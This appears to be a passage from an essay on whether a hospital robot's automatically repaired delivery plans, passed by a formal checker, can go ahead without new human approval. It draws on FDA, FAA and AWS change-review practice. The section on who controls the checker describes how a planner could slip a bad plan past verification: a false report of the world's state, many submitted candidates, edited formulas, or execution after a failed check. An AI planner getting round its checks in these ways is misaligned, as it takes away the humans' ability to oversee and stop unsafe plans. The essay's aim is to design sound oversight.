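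| Event | What it shows about the model | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| A nurse closes a door, and the model allows for this | no error | use the strategy or a checked repair |
| A trolley blocks a corridor that the model shows as free | at least one error, perhaps more nearby | correct the model, confirm the facts on the detour, then re-check |
| The robot stops moving and nobody knows why | possibly an error anywhere | stay in a safe place and ask a person |

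The best reply to the objection is that a new approval often has the same weakness. If a manager in her office is looking at the same map as the planner, her approval adds no evidence about the corridor. New observations help more. Before the robot enters the ward, it can use a hospital camera to check whether the disinfection door is clear and a sensor to read the fluid level. A nurse on the ward could confirm both at a glance.

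However, people often know why a move is blocked. A trolley and a strip of barrier tape may each appear in the model as a single blocked move. Someone who knows the tape marks a chemical spill would keep the robot out of the whole wing, but Guo and colleagues' graph update deletes only the moves the robot has learned are impossible. The new route may then pass the spill from the other side and still satisfy every formula.

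A passed check can therefore replace a new approval only if the cause of the failure is known and the facts on which the new steps depend have been confirmed. A shield doesn't remove these conditions, because its guarantee also depends on a model.

### Who controls the checker

A sound checker never accepts a plan that violates the specification in the model. But real checkers can have bugs, and a planner that submits many candidates is more likely to trigger one. Suppose a faulty checker accepts one bad plan in 1,000, and the planner submits 200 bad candidates during a difficult repair. If the errors are independent, the checker has about an 18% chance of accepting at least one.

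The planning software can also affect the result without changing the checker. If a language model both proposes the repair and reports the state of the world, a mistaken report that the robot is clean is enough to get a bad plan accepted. The check loses its value if the same software can edit the formulas, or if, as in GAVEL's published algorithm, the robot executes the plan even after the last attempt fails the check.

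Engineers can remove most of these weaknesses. A checker for a fixed plan needs little more than table look-ups, so it can be short enough for a person to inspect. For strategies, a certificate such as Livingston's reach annotation also keeps the checker simple. The checker can run on a separate computer, use sensor data and logs that the planner can't edit, and reject a plan whenever it can't reach a verdict. The motors should then respond only to the exact plan that passed.

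### Ten small repairs

Suppose the robot's round takes 20 minutes, the vaccines it carries stay cold for 30 minutes, and there is still no rule about travel time. Over several months, ten repairs each lengthen the round by 5%, and every version satisfies all the formulas. Since 1.05¹⁰ is about 1.63, the round then takes almost 33 minutes. The vaccines have been getting too warm since the ninth repair, which lengthened the round from 29.5 minutes to 31.

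A person who reviewed each repair separately might have approved all ten, because an extra minute or so looks harmless. Asking for a new approval each time doesn't solve the problem unless the reviewer compares the repair with the originally approved plan. A limit of 20% over the originally approved time would have stopped the fourth repair, which brings the total increase to 22%.

Such a limit works only for quantities that somebody has thought to measure. To cover other quantities, the hospital can also limit the number of repairs, for instance by asking the manager to approve the whole plan again after every third repair. The hospital should also remove detours once the obstacle is gone, which Livingston's patching method doesn't do.

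Some comparisons can't accumulate like this. If every repaired plan uses only rooms that its predecessor used, the tenth version uses only rooms from the original. "Uses no new rooms" is transitive, so it carries over through any number of steps, unlike "is at most 5% longer". The checker also tests every version against the same written formulas, so they don't cause this problem either, as long as nobody weakens them.

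### Permission to rely on the check

Even if all five premises are true, they show only that the manager would have no new reason to refuse the repair, not that she has agreed to it. A program doesn't gain her authority by predicting her decision correctly. Her actual agreement matters after an accident, when the hospital has to establish who accepted the risk.

The manager can fill this gap in advance by approving, along with the plan, a rule that lets the robot carry out certain kinds of repair if they pass certain checks. Medicine, aviation and cloud computing already have procedures for deciding which changes need a new review.

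### Changes to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before sale, and manufacturers generally have to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This is a burden for makers of devices that use machine learning, who may want to retrain them often. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer describe future changes in its application, so that the FDA can review them together with the device. The FDA issued the final version of its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025.

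The plan describes the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. It carries out the tests itself. In the FDA's December 2024 edition of the guidance, several recommendations address the same problems as the five premises:

- The manufacturer keeps the test data separate from the data it uses for development.
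- It compares each new version with both the original device and the most recent version, and it assesses the combined effect of all the planned changes.
- If a change fails its acceptance criteria and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it records the failure and doesn't make the change.
- It informs users about changes and considers whether to let them opt out of an update.

A significant change outside the plan will probably need a new application, and so will most changes to the plan itself. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) also reports the second rule in its summary of the August 2025 edition. The equivalent for the hospital would be to forbid the robot from rewriting the rule that lets it repair its own plans.

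Ballard Spahr also describes a safeguard against gradual change. Manufacturers who apply by showing that a new device is equivalent to an existing one must compare it with the existing device as it was before any changes under its plan. They can use a later version only after the FDA has cleared that version too. The hospital could similarly compare each repaired plan with the last plan that a person approved.

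The resemblance to plan repair is limited because the FDA recommends a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can describe and test in advance, while a robot's planner produces detours that nobody has listed. These detours are most like the changes that software makes automatically, for which the FDA suggests setting boundaries. For the robot, a list of permitted corridors with a time limit would be such a boundary. But the manufacturer relies on performance tests with patient data, while the hospital's checker proves that a plan satisfies its formulas in the model.

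### Changes to aircraft software

Aircraft designs also change after approval. Under the US regulation 14 CFR 21.93, a change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability or other characteristics that affect airworthiness. Most other changes are major. Whether a change is minor or major determines when and how closely the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gets involved, according to ASA (2009), a trade body's edited version of a draft FAA circular.

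Engineers use a change impact analysis to find what else a change could affect. AIA (2022), an aerospace industry report on security, recommends that they list the parts they are changing and then the unchanged parts that the change may affect. The risk determines the class of the change, and the nature of the change helps determine what the engineers must verify again. In the hospital, the kitchen visit after a detour through the ward is an unchanged part that the detour may affect.

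For the software itself, the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises the industry standard DO-178C as one acceptable way to show compliance. The agency's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017) gives advice on impact analysis. The FAA lists this document as active, but it complements the standard and isn't formal guidance, so engineers still have to use their judgement.

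Under the FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018), FAA staff or authorised outside experts review documents and records, mainly by sampling. How closely they look depends partly on how critical and novel the software is, and on the applicant's experience. Some software tools need their own qualification before their results count towards certification. Before official ground and flight tests, inspectors check that the aircraft has the correct software version.

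Aviation is therefore a weak precedent for dropping human approval. Even minor changes have an approval process, and the changed software is analyzed before it enters service. Plan repair can still borrow the practice of classifying changes by their effect instead of their size. Replacing one room in a plan is a small edit, but it can have a large effect if the new room is an isolation ward.

### Changes to access policies

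Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers an automatic check, *CheckNoNewAccess*, that tests whether an edited access policy allows anything the existing version doesn't. Access policies determine who may do what with a company's data and computers. According to AWS's *Checks for validating policies*, a program translates the policies into logical statements, and general-purpose and specialised solvers then look for new access. If they can't reach a definite answer, the check fails.

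An example in AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* starts with a policy that allows users to start and stop only the machines tagged with their own user name. The edited policy omits the tag condition, so the check fails.

A person can still make the final decision. In AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks*, the check is an optional step for a user editing a policy, who then reviews and saves the permissions. The AWS announcement also describes a system that runs the check whenever a developer proposes a change and posts failed results as comments to help the company decide whether to accept it. AWS presents the check as a remedy for slow manual reviews, but the announcement gives no measurements of time saved or mistakes avoided.

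This check is mathematically close to re-checking a plan because it uses logical proof to compare an old version with a new one. "Allows no new access" is transitive, so a series of edits that each pass can't gradually expand what the policy allows. A company can also compare each new version with a fixed reference policy instead of the previous version, which sets an upper limit on permissions.

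But the check detects only new access. A policy that allows nothing passes, even if the company's programs stop working, just as a robot that never leaves the dock breaks no safety constraint. According to the AWS documentation, the check also uses only the text of the policies. If somebody moves patient records into a folder that the old policy already covered, the check finds no new access.

The hospital could use the same idea by comparing the rooms and actions in a repaired plan with those in the approved one. If the repair adds no rooms or actions, the plan needs only the usual temporal-logic check. A detour through the ward adds a room, so that plan would go to the manager for approval.

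### Certification at run time

John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, proposed in *Runtime Certification* (2008) that part of certification could happen while a system is running. Certifiers traditionally inspect finished software and its documentation, but an adaptive system may create some of its functions during operation. Rushby therefore suggested basing certification on an assurance case, an explicit argument that connects safety claims with the evidence for them. Run-time verification could supply some of this evidence.

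The five premises could form the outline of such a case for the hospital. Before the first errand, the manager and the engineers would review the evidence that the rules are right, the checker is sound and the permitted repairs leave everything else that matters unchanged. They would leave open the items that depend on the particular repair, such as the result of the check and the state of the detour. The robot would fill these in during the errand, or ask for help if it couldn't.

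A monitor can provide evidence for a claim in this case, but it can't judge whether the claims are sufficient. People have to do that in advance, and they may leave something out. Run-time certification therefore moves much of the human decision earlier, when the manager can consider it without a robot waiting in the corridor.

### Other ways to handle repairs

The hospital can also ask for a new approval for every repair, review a sample of repairs, approve a class of repairs in advance, or let the robot proceed while giving people notice and a right to stop it. Suppose its robots make 200 repairs a day, reviewing each one takes three minutes, reading a notice takes ten seconds, and the class approved in advance covers 90% of repairs.

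| Arrangement | Repairs that wait for a person | Staff time per day |
|---|---|---|
| New approval every time | 200 | 10 hours |
| Review of one in ten afterwards | 0 | 1 hour |
| Class approved in advance | 20 | 1 hour, plus the work of defining the class |
| Notice and a right to stop | 0 | 33 minutes, if somebody reads every notice |

Requiring a new approval for every repair makes it clear who is responsible, and the reviewer may notice a problem that no formula covers. But the robots have to wait, and reviewers get tired. Reviewers may also miss a larger share of bad repairs when these are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner studied a similar problem in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), where volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

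Frequent warnings cause a related problem. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006), a review of research on prescribing software, found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of safety alerts. Many of these decisions were probably right, but people who dismiss most warnings may also dismiss an important one. Neither study involved repaired plans, so the figures can't predict how often a hospital manager would make a mistake. But they suggest that reviewing 200 requests a day, almost all harmless, would be a poor use of her attention.

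Sampling takes less time and can show whether the rules work in practice. But if the hospital reviews a random tenth of its repairs and a fault affects ten of them, there is a 35% chance that all ten will be missed. A review done afterwards also can't prevent harm. The FAA's reviewers are in a better position because they sample evidence before approving the software and can still withhold approval.

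Approving a class of repairs in advance gives the manager time to think and removes the wait for routine detours. But she has to imagine the harmful repairs that the class would allow, and the experiments with example plans showed that people are often bad at this. She can start with a narrow class and widen it after reviewing the repairs that fall outside it. Those repairs are fewer and more unusual than the full set, so she may review them more carefully.

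Giving someone notice and the right to stop the robot works only if they have time to respond. A 40-second detour may be over before the manager opens the message, so her silence doesn't show that she agreed. The notice should explain what has changed and go to someone who can see the robot, such as a nurse on the ward. The robot also needs a safe place to stop, because it would block the fire escape if the nurse stopped it in the service passage.

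The hospital can choose a different arrangement for each kind of repair. For example, it could approve routine detours in advance as a class and have a sample reviewed later, but require the manager's approval for a repair that sends the robot into a new room. Waiting for approval can cause harm if the robot is carrying blood samples that are about to spoil. For such deliveries, the manager should decide beforehand what happens if nobody answers. The robot could, for instance, return to the nearest nurses' station, where a porter would take over.
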